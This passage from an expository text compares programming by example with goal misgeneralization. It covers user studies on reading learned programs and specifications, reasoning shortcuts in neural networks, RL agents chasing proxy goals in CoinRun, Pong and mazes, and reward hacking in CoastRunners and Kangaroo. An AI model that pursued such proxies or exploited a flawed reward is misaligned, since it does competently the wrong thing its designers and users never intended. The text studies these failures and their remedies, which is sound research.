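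In the study by Mayer and colleagues, 27 of the 29 participants used the question panel when it was available. Only 13 used the program viewer, although the tool opened it for them, and most of those 13 did not report trying its list of alternatives. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the usefulness of the questions 5.4 on average and that of the viewer 4.2. These results surprised Mayer and colleagues, because expert users of an earlier Microsoft tool had complained that they couldn't see its programs. After Microsoft added an option to display the program, one of the same experts complained that it was incomprehensible. Since so few people used the viewer, its use is unlikely to explain the whole drop in errors. Mayer and colleagues suggest that its presence may have led people to look at the screen more carefully. More than 50 other people began the study and gave up before the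 end, so the 29 were probably more patient than most.

English descriptions don't always make a program easy to judge. In the paper's demonstration, FlashProg finds the authors in a bibliography by taking the text between the first space and the first full stop after a word in "CamelCase". Programmers use that term for joined words with capitals inside, such as "FlashFill", but in FlashProg's language it also covers an ordinary capitalized word like "Wang". The program is correct, but a programmer who read "CamelCase" in the usual sense would expect it to fail.

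### The apartment with three bathrooms

Mayer's participants could ignore the program. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed people a model whether or not they asked for it, and measured how well they caught its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

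The model was a linear formula. Its simplest version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula with its numbers, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the last ones had strange layouts. The strangest had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula does not include the number of bedrooms, it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, more than any sensible buyer would pay for them, so a careful participant should have estimated a price well below the model's.

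| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of showing the formula, for the three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People stayed closer to the model's excessive price |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | The same |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
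| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Without the warning, people stayed closer to the excessive price; with it, no significant difference |

In three of the four experiments, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistake. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions much more accurately, but they were no more likely to notice when a prediction was absurd.

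Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers took attention away from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since a sentence pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage. The third fits too, because people who had already priced an apartment themselves had looked at its layout. Seeing the formula gave no measurable advantage in either experiment.

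Reading the formula did help the researchers prepare the test, for which they needed apartments that the model would misprice. The formula gave bathrooms a large weight with nothing to offset it, so they expected the model to misprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. They point out that such apartments would have been harder to find with a black box. The participants had the same formula, but they were pricing one apartment after another, while the researchers were looking for ways to make the model fail.

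These experiments involved laypeople, a single kind of model and a numerical estimate, and reading a short program is a different activity. But a spreadsheet user who glances at a formula while filling in a column is in much the same position as the participants, and few users will try to think of a name that the formula would handle wrongly.

### Checking the rules for a robot

In programming by example, the closest equivalent to the researchers' task is to read a program and decide whether it is right for every input. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory asked people to do this for rules that govern a simulated robot. The rules were in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for saying what must happen and when. It has two operators that matter here:

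- G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from time a to time b.
- F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment between a and b.

Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of an opponent. Somebody proposes this specification:

G[0,30] (distance to opponent > 1) and F[0,40] (at the goal)

The specification is easy to put into English: stay more than one space away for 30 steps, and reach the goal at some point in the first 40. A robot that arrives at step 35 obeys the specification but still loses. A specification is *valid* if every route that satisfies it wins, so a single losing route that satisfies it is enough to refute it, but finding winning routes doesn't prove it valid, however many there are.

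Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 people 30 such problems each. Each problem showed a map and a specification, and participants decided whether the specification was valid, could lead to a loss, or was impossible to satisfy. The specifications were presented as formulas, indented English or decision trees. The average score was 45%. Half of the problems had valid specifications, so a person who approved everything without reading would have scored 50% on average.

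People usually recognized valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a tree made no significant difference. People more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). Participants tended to be overconfident, especially those familiar with formal methods, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

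People might score low at reading formulas only because they haven't worked through any cases. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to address this by making people draw routes on the map. Most of the 55 participants were in three groups that each judged ten specifications. One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, the software also rejected any route that broke the specification.

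| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50%. All three groups did better than that and did not differ significantly from one another, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. These figures leave out eight people who had stopped trying.

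The routes people drew may explain why the extra work achieved so little. People who drew routes that obeyed the specification were more likely to judge it correctly when it was valid, but more likely to judge it wrongly when it was invalid. In the invalid cases, they approved the specification after finding three winning routes, though a single losing route that obeyed it would have shown that it was invalid. Some people who correctly rejected a specification seem to have done so for a bad reason, since the specification didn't allow the losing route they gave. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught, and then check whether the rules would stop it.

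Hurley and colleagues describe the whole task as a search for cases that meet the requirements but violate the intent. They suggest training people to look for such cases, recruiting people who already do so for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, or having the software generate borderline routes for people to inspect. They tested none of these ideas, and many of their participants were novices who had one short session to learn an unfamiliar notation.

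People can read formal languages with some success. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students in a specification course who correctly interpreted the symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and operations that the specification had left incomplete 63% of the time. They also cite a study in which people who knew a related logic did well at translating its formulas into English. People seem to be less accurate about what follows from a text than about what it says, and less accurate still when the important fact is one the text leaves out.

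### When learned programs do teach people something

Some experiments with learned programs have had better results. They belong to a line of research on what the computer scientist Donald Michie called ultra-strong machine learning, where a system has to teach people something as well as learn it. Researchers measure this by comparing two groups. One studies examples alone, the other also studies what the machine learned, and the benefit is the difference between their average scores on new problems:

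benefit = average score with the machine's explanation − average score without it

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found people benefited from machine-learned logic programs in three settings. In one, people learned about relations between objects by reading the programs. In the other two, text or pictures derived from the programs taught people a winning strategy for a game and helped them rediscover merge sort, an efficient way to put a list in order. The benefit depended on the explanation being simple relative to the problem, and people did worse with an explanation that took more effort to absorb than the problem took to solve.

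The explanations in those two studies came from templates that experts wrote by hand. Ai and colleagues tried to replace the experts with language models. Their system learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. Several language models then turned the learned program into plain English. Other language models rated these explanations above the hand-written templates that had worked in earlier studies.

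People who read the generated explanations did no better than those who learned from examples alone, either on circuits or on two related problems. Short explanations by an expert helped, but only learners who had started out stronger. Ai and colleagues call these results exploratory. When they read the generated explanations before the trial, they also found that some that the language models had rated highly contained a critical error, because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

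A plain-English explanation can therefore contain errors of its own, like the variable name `last_name` for a value that was really the second word in the FlashFill++ example. Even the successful studies show only that people can learn a correct strategy from a readable program, whereas a spreadsheet user needs to know whether the program's strategy is correct. A user who reads a program and learns that it takes the second word has understood the program but learned the wrong rule for surnames.

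### The input nobody thinks of

People can recognize some wrong programs by reading them, without running them. A reader can see that a program is only a lookup table, or that it mentions individual trains by name. The developers in Peleg and colleagues' study could tell at once that alphabetical order had no place in a program for finding the most frequent pair of letters. The asthma rule is another example. In each case, the program's text contains something that a reader who knows the subject will recognize as a mistake.

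A missing case leaves no such trace. Of the four faulty file-name programs described earlier, the one that inserts "_old" after the fifth character looks suspicious because nothing about file names makes five characters special. The one that replaces ".txt" with "_old.txt" looks fine if the reader has only text files in mind. It fails on "budget.csv" because it has no rule for other extensions, and to find that error the reader has to think of a file that isn't ".txt".

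This is also why a reader can understand "the second word" and still accept it as a rule for finding surnames. They have to think of test names themselves, and if every name they think of has two words, they may become more confident in the rule. Something similar may have happened to Siu and colleagues' participants, who were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss.

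Reading a program is more useful when it suggests inputs to try. For each constant and condition, a reader can ask which inputs would make it matter. "The second word" should lead a reader to ask about names with one word or three, and ".txt" about other extensions. This is how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got from a weight on bathrooms to an apartment with three of them. The reader can then run the program on the new input and check the output, which takes seconds and requires no skill in following code. But the reader has to want to find a mistake, and most participants in these studies, like most users, were trying to get a task done.

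A system can do part of this work by showing the rows on which candidate programs disagree, as in the previous section, or by warning that a row looks unusual, as in the fourth apartment experiment. Neither method requires the user to imagine anything, but both work only if the data contains a row that reveals the problem.

### When a name does not match what it stands for

The words in a program can also mislead the reader. In the pneumonia data, heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of the patients. Zero was the code for "not measured or assumed normal", and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues worked this out from the odd shape of the heart-rate graph. Someone who saw only the words "heart rate" in a rule would have had no reason to suspect it.

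The problem is more serious in programs that get their basic facts from a neural network. Such a program might use a network to recognize things in a photograph and then apply a readable rule to the network's output. People can read the rule, but what its terms refer to depends on the network.

Take a corridor with a light switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Let c1 be 1 if the first switch is up and 0 if it is down, let c2 do the same for the second, and let y be 1 if the lamp is on. Then

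y = c1 XOR c2

where XOR means that one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. Suppose a developer writes this rule and trains a network to recognize the switches. The training photographs have labels for the lamp but none for the switches, so training can only adjust the network until the rule gives the right answer for the lamp. The network could learn to report "up" for up and "down" for down. It could also learn the reverse:

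| First switch (c1) | Second switch (c2) | Lamp (y) | Network's c1 | Network's c2 | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inverting both values never changes whether they differ, so the last column always matches the lamp. The program's answers are all correct and its rule is the one an electrician would write, but the network labels every switch in every photograph incorrectly. Marconato and colleagues (2023) study such failures, called *reasoning shortcuts*.

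Nobody will notice the error as long as the program only predicts the lamp. Suppose the developer reuses the network in a new rule meant to send a warning whenever the first switch is up. This rule uses c1 alone, so it is wrong every time. A rule that needs both switches up (c1 AND c2) is right when the switches differ and wrong when they match. Both rules would look correct to anyone who read them.

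None of the safeguards from earlier sections can distinguish the two networks. More photographs with lamp labels do not help, because both networks fit every possible photograph labeled this way. A preference for simplicity does not help either, because inverting an output does not make a network bigger. A test on new photographs also fails if it checks only the lamp.

### How often it happens, and what prevents it

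In the two-switch example, a network that sees the whole photograph can in principle report any pair of values for each of the four positions of the switches. For each position, two of the four possible pairs give the right answer for the lamp. So 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of assigning pairs to positions fit every photograph, and only one of them is correct. If the developer crops the photograph so that the network sees one switch at a time, only two of the 16 remain possible: the correct assignment and the one that inverts both switches.

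Of the training runs that end in either the correct network or the inverted one, about half should end with the switches inverted. A network's last layer normally starts with random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative. Flipping the signs of those weights turns every "up" into a "down" but leaves the lamp predictions, and therefore the training, unchanged. So for every starting point that leads to the correct network, there is an equally likely one that leads to the inverted network. This calculation is for an idealized case, and many practical rules have less symmetry than XOR and leave fewer alternatives.

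The most direct remedy is to label a switch. One photograph with the note "first switch up" is enough to tell the correct network from the inverted one. A real network makes occasional mistakes, so a developer would want several labeled photographs, but far fewer than the training set contains.

A second task can also rule out the inverted network, without labels for the switches. Suppose the photographs show another lamp, which is on only when both switches are up. The inverted network would predict that this lamp is on when both switches are down, so training would reject it. If the network sees the whole photograph, the second lamp reduces the 16 possibilities to four. The remaining mistakes are all about which switch is up when only one is, because neither lamp depends on that.

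A developer can also train several copies of the network from different random starts and compare their outputs for the switches. By the symmetry argument, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. Comparing their lamp predictions wouldn't help, because those are all correct. If the copies disagree about the switches, the training data don't determine the meaning of "up", and the developer can ask a person about any photograph to settle it. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the copies could share a mistake caused by the data or the network's design.

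A reader can also catch the inversion if they see more than the program's text. If the program displays "first switch: down" beside a photograph of a switch that is plainly up, anyone can see the problem, because switches are easy to recognize. But if the network reports something like "early-stage tissue damage", only a specialist can check it, and other readers will probably rely on the name. Siu and colleagues cite work in which even computer scientists trained in a formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned things from the real world.

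A developer who looks at a few photographs can still miss a partial inversion. A network that can tell day from night could report both switches correctly in daylight and invert both in the dark, and its lamp predictions would still be right at all hours. Labels on daytime photographs would not rule this out, although it is less likely than a complete inversion because networks often treat similar images alike. If the network can tell k kinds of photograph apart, it can read the switches in 2^k ways that predict every lamp correctly, and the written rule is c1 XOR c2 in all of them. To exclude the wrong ones, a developer needs at least one labeled switch from each kind of photograph.

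## How far the comparison with goal misgeneralization holds

A network that reads both switches upside down still predicts the lamp correctly, so training never corrects it. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning, where researchers train an agent by rewarding what it does in an environment such as a game. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can stay competent in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal, which they call *goal misgeneralization*.

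### The coin at the end of the level

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The rest of the level varied, so the agent had to learn to run and jump rather than just memorize a route.

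Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

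Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and when they moved it, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Nothing in training favored color over shape, just as nothing in the Turing and Hopper examples favors "Lovelace" over "King".

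### When the reward itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is different from a badly chosen reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the standard example of a badly chosen reward, from a boat race called CoastRunners. The researchers rewarded the in-game score, assuming that it reflected progress toward the finish. But the layout of the targets that gave points let an agent score highly without finishing the course, and the trained agent did so. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

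Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how well the agent scores on its training reward. An agent that exploits a wrong reward scores well on it, as the boat did, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly as soon as the coin moves. In programming by example, a wrong reward corresponds to a mistyped output such as "Turign", and goal misgeneralization corresponds to examples that are all correct but too few. A user can give too few examples and also mistype one, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a developer can likewise cause both problems at once when training an AI.

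### What counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires low reward in the new environment and behavior that looks directed at something. To judge the second part, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the system took. Under one, it is an agent trying to earn some reward R. Under the other, it is a "device" that follows some fixed habit d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards

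p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible habits

Here η is a prior, so applying the definition requires judging which goals are likely before observing the system. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent. It gave 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

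Shah and colleagues' definition covers more cases. It applies to any learning system and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, while its actual behavior there fits some other task instead. They include an example with no neural network at all, in which an assistant learns to book flights from a user called Alice. It scores each flight with a formula:

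score = w1 · cost + w2 · stops + w3 · (1 if any flight is at night)

The assistant searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. In the table, the first two lists come from the paper's constraints and the third is invented.

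| List | Cost | Stops | Night | Score, true weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | yes | **−10** | **9** |
| First | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | yes | **−11** | **10** |
| Second | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| New | 3 | 0 | no | **−3** | 3 |
| New | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | **11** |

The bold score is the highest in its list. On each training list, Alice booked the only non-stop flight, and both sets of weights fit those choices. On the new list, both flights are non-stop, and the assistant books the expensive night flight.

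This is very close to programming by example. A search found a short formula that fits every example, and anybody can read it. A reader might catch the mistake, because a weight of +1 on cost means Alice enjoys paying more.

By the same definition, "the second word" could count as goal misgeneralization. The program competently does something unintended, and a small change, from 2 to −1, would make it return the last word as intended. Shah and colleagues include a nearly comparable case, an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the surname program doesn't qualify, because it doesn't take a series of actions toward a goal. So whether wrong spreadsheet programs are a case of goal misgeneralization or only resemble it depends on the definition.

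### The comparison, term by term

| Programming by example | Training an agent | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Training situations and their rewards | An example states the right output; a reward only scores what the agent did |
| Consistent programs | Policies with equal training reward | A consistent program fits exactly; training usually stops at "good enough" |
| Ranking function | Inductive bias of the network and the training method | Developers can inspect and edit a ranking function |
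| Row nobody has filled in | Situation met in deployment | An agent's action changes which situation it meets next |
| Distinguishing input | Level with the coin in the middle | A synthesizer can sometimes find one without help |

The match is closest in the second row. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies under every training distribution. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective elsewhere. Like Mitchell's argument about learners without a bias, the proof shows that the training data do not determine what is learned, but it does not show how often the wrong thing is learned.

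*Inductive bias* is another name for the bias that Mitchell described. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler to detect than the real goal or that come up more often. In one of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. After training with few keys and many chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key in a game with twice as many keys as chests.

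Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple mathematical picture of how training chooses. Suppose a model behaves as a mixture of fixed policies, using policy i with probability w_i, and reinforcement learning changes only these probabilities. Let r_i be the average training reward of policy i and r̄ the average for the whole mixture. If each w_i is proportional to e^(η_i), then gradient ascent on the reward changes η_i at the rate

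w_i · (r_i − r̄)

The probability of any policy with less than the highest reward falls toward zero. Among policies that share the highest reward r*, the gap η_i − η_j changes at the rate (w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄). This rate is positive whenever policy i started out more likely than policy j, so policy i's lead grows.

For example, suppose that two policies always succeed in training and a third always fails, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. According to the equations, by the time the failing policy is down to 2%, the other two are at about 73% and 25%. Their ratio has gone from 5:3 to roughly 3:1, although training gave no evidence for either over the other. In this idealized model, reinforcement learning amplifies an initial difference in probability between equally successful policies. By contrast, sampling programs from a language model and discarding the failures leaves the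 relative probabilities of the remaining programs unchanged.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model with two such policies, named Alice and Bob. Each multiple-choice question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on only the questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on those labeled B from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Because the researchers planted these policies, the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but gives little evidence of how common it is.

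Developers usually don't know which preferences a model starts with. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for training sets that look ordinary but change a language model's behavior in unrelated areas. They collected 6,575 of them across eight kinds of behavior. An earlier example, found by hand, is that training on outdated bird names can give a model a 19th-century persona. Ye and colleagues selected for data whose effects would surprise a human reader, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data has such effects. They also found that frontier language models predicted the effects better than people did. A ranking function is far easier to anticipate, since its designer can run it on any example and see what it ranks first.

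### Rivals that nobody can list

Shah and colleagues suggest an equivalent of the version space for agents, which would keep all the functions that fit the training data and let a person decide whenever those functions differ. They add that this could be too cautious if it requires the functions to be unanimous, and that otherwise it depends heavily on the prior.

Developers also cannot list every network that fits, so they would have to train several copies and compare them. That might well have failed in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior whichever random starting point they used, so the copies would mostly have run to the right together, and comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

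The agent's goal is also harder to establish than a program's rule. A reader can see the 2 in the program for "the second word". Langosco and colleagues had to infer "go right" from the agent's behavior, and "go to the wall" explained that behavior equally well, since every level ended in a wall. So they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, which supports "go right".

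The training method has a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In the same test, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and lower ones beyond it. Two parts of one system had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin, so it isn't obvious which to call "the agent's goal".

"Goal" may be too strong a word for a behavior that appears in only a small share of runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that had to cross a grid containing a key it didn't need. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs. The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress in games.

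An agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than a wrong program, though, because it can use its skills against the user. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its score falling. A program that returns the wrong surname spoils only the rows it gets wrong.

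### Where the right answer is already available

People who train agents have an advantage over spreadsheet users because they have a reward function. In CoinRun, that function was correct for every level, including levels with the coin in the middle, which the developers had not trained on. A spreadsheet user provides only examples. Only the user can decide the right output for "Ada King Lovelace", and they may not have done so.

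*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top left corner. Suppose that finding the cheese scores 1, and that 1% of the training mazes have it somewhere else. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes in deployment, the same mouse could fail 90% of the time.

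Their first theorem generalizes this. If the share of telling mazes in training is no larger than the tolerance, some policy that passes training will pursue the proxy in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, without accounting for inductive bias. In CoinRun, agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels were telling.

The remedy is to stop averaging. A policy's *regret* in a maze is the best achievable score there minus the score it gets. *Minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

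minimize over policies π: max over mazes θ of [ best score in θ − score of π in θ ]

The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze where this means missing the cheese, however rare such mazes are. In the simplest case, where the policy can see the whole maze, some policy has no regret in any maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and in any mixture of mazes it meets in deployment. This is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem.

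Existing training methods only approximate minimax regret, using an adversary that keeps choosing mazes in which the agent does badly. In the paper's grid-world experiments, agents trained this way were more robust than agents trained on randomly drawn mazes, but some still misgeneralized.

The adversary plays the same role as the prover that returned a counterexample whenever a program was wrong in Padhi and colleagues' experiments. Both need a way to judge answers nobody has given before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. A developer who can't trust the reward in those situations has no reliable way to judge new answers, like the spreadsheet user.

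### The paddle that followed the other paddle

If an agent's policy were a readable program, someone could perhaps find the wrong goal by reading it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which this worked. The agents play Atari games in readable steps. One component lists the objects on the screen, and fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree.

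In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The tree for this game selected actions using the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball's position. This seemed strange, so Delfosse and colleagues examined how the opponent moves. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, and the heights of the two had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball's image also flickers, which may have made the paddle the more reliable signal.

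Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The readable agent dropped to the level of random play. So did ordinary neural networks, which evidently depended on seeing the opponent too. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the networks had looked sensible, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. As with the asthma rule, reading one model led researchers to a defect in models they couldn't read.

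Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In ordinary Pong, it averaged 17.5 points and the old agent averaged 17.2. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so nobody could have found the problem from the scores.

Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but the test with the hidden opponent doesn't establish a wrong goal in Langosco and colleagues' sense, because an agent that plays no better than random has lost its competence. A better test is one in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. An agent that competently kept level with the motionless paddle while the ball went past would be pursuing the wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues also ran this test, but they put more weight on the one with the hidden opponent.

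Removing an input worked because a player can do well at Pong without watching the opponent. The same fix would not work in CoinRun, because an agent has to move right to reach most coins. Removing an input also doesn't correct a wrong reward. In the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points, so the agents learned to stay and punch them. The researchers had to add a reward for getting closer to the joey.

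The case also makes readability look a little more useful than it is. The object list came from a nearly perfect extractor that reads the game's memory. Pong has only three moving objects, and a reader needed no special knowledge to expect the ball to matter.

### Do policies written as programs generalize better?

Some researchers have also claimed that policies written as programs perform better in new situations, whether or not anyone reads them. Inala and colleagues argued this in 2020 for small state machines, which switch between a few modes when a condition such as "too close to the car in front" holds. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) reports a similar advantage for programs that steer a robot around a grid. When training covered only some of the possible layouts, program-like policies lost the least performance on the rest.

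Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reran several of these comparisons and found that the networks had often been at a disadvantage for other reasons. In a car-racing simulator, the original networks crashed on every new track, while the programs finished. But the programs also drove more slowly, taking 61 seconds to lap one training track, compared with 54 for the networks. When Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete that track, but 76% of those finished one new track and 69% finished another. All four networks that learned a harder track finished both of its test tracks.

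In the grid tasks, the programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, whereas some of the networks had received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same narrow view, plus its last action. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on 100-by-100 grids after training on much smaller ones.

| Task | Synthesized program | Network that sees the whole grid | Simple network with a narrow view |
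|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

An agent with a narrow view can learn "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. So at least part of the programs' advantage came from which inputs their language made available. Flash Fill's language likewise supplied much of its bias before any ranking took place.

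Inala and colleagues' parking task, in which an agent has to leave a parking space, gave a mixed result. The test spaces were tighter than those in training. On average, the state machines' success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in testing, while the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The state machines therefore lost much less performance, but the two did about equally well in the tighter spaces. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

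Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should look for programs' advantage in tasks that need structures that are hard for networks to learn, such as a queue of places still to explore. In a maze with few walls, a search guided by a language model found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on mazes of any size. The network scored about 0.1 even on the small mazes. The search was run only once, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, so the result is more of an illustration than a fair comparison.

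Almost all of this evidence concerns competence. A car that crashes on a sharp bend has failed to drive, whereas goal misgeneralization would mean driving well toward the wrong place. A program whose skills generalize better could even do more harm if it has the wrong target. The Pong tree had the wrong target even though it was readable.

### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every input, which no amount of testing can do. If P is a program and S is a specification, *formal verification* establishes that

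S(x, P(x)) holds for every input x

Short programs make this much easier. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that an automatic solver took 0.49 seconds to prove that a racing controller written as a program was smooth, which roughly means that its commands don't change abruptly. On unfamiliar tracks, the paper's program controllers crashed less often than networks but still had a lot of room for improvement. A proof of smoothness doesn't rule out crashes, because a controller can steer a car off the road without any abrupt commands.

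The proof does not show that S is what the user wanted. If a system inferred S from examples, the ambiguity is now in the specification instead of the program. Given the Turing and Hopper examples, the system might write the specification "the output is the second word of the input", and a program that returns the second word would satisfy it on every name. Similarly, one could prove that Alice's assistant always books the flight with the highest learned score, and it would still book the expensive one at night. Somebody could read the specification before approving it, but the participants who judged rules for a robot did little better than guessing at that task, and sometimes worse.

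Defenders of verified programs can reply that a specification need not come from examples or describe the whole task. A person can write a limited requirement and have the program proved to meet it. For surnames, the requirement could be that the output is a piece of the input. A program that always returns "Turing" fails this, and so does the one that returns "banana" for long names. The guarantee holds for names from any office, whereas the Occam bound covers only names drawn in the same way as the examples. "The last word", "the second word" and "the text after the first space" all pass, so the requirement isn't enough to choose among them, but it does keep made-up names out of the column.

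For a dangerous machine, a proven limit on its behavior could matter more than getting the task exactly right. A proof that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed is useful whatever task the arm performs. The Singapore Consensus proposal to turn part of what a system has learned into verified code could provide such limits without settling the system's goal. Someone still has to think of the right limits, and a missing limit in a specification is as hard to notice as a missing case in a program.

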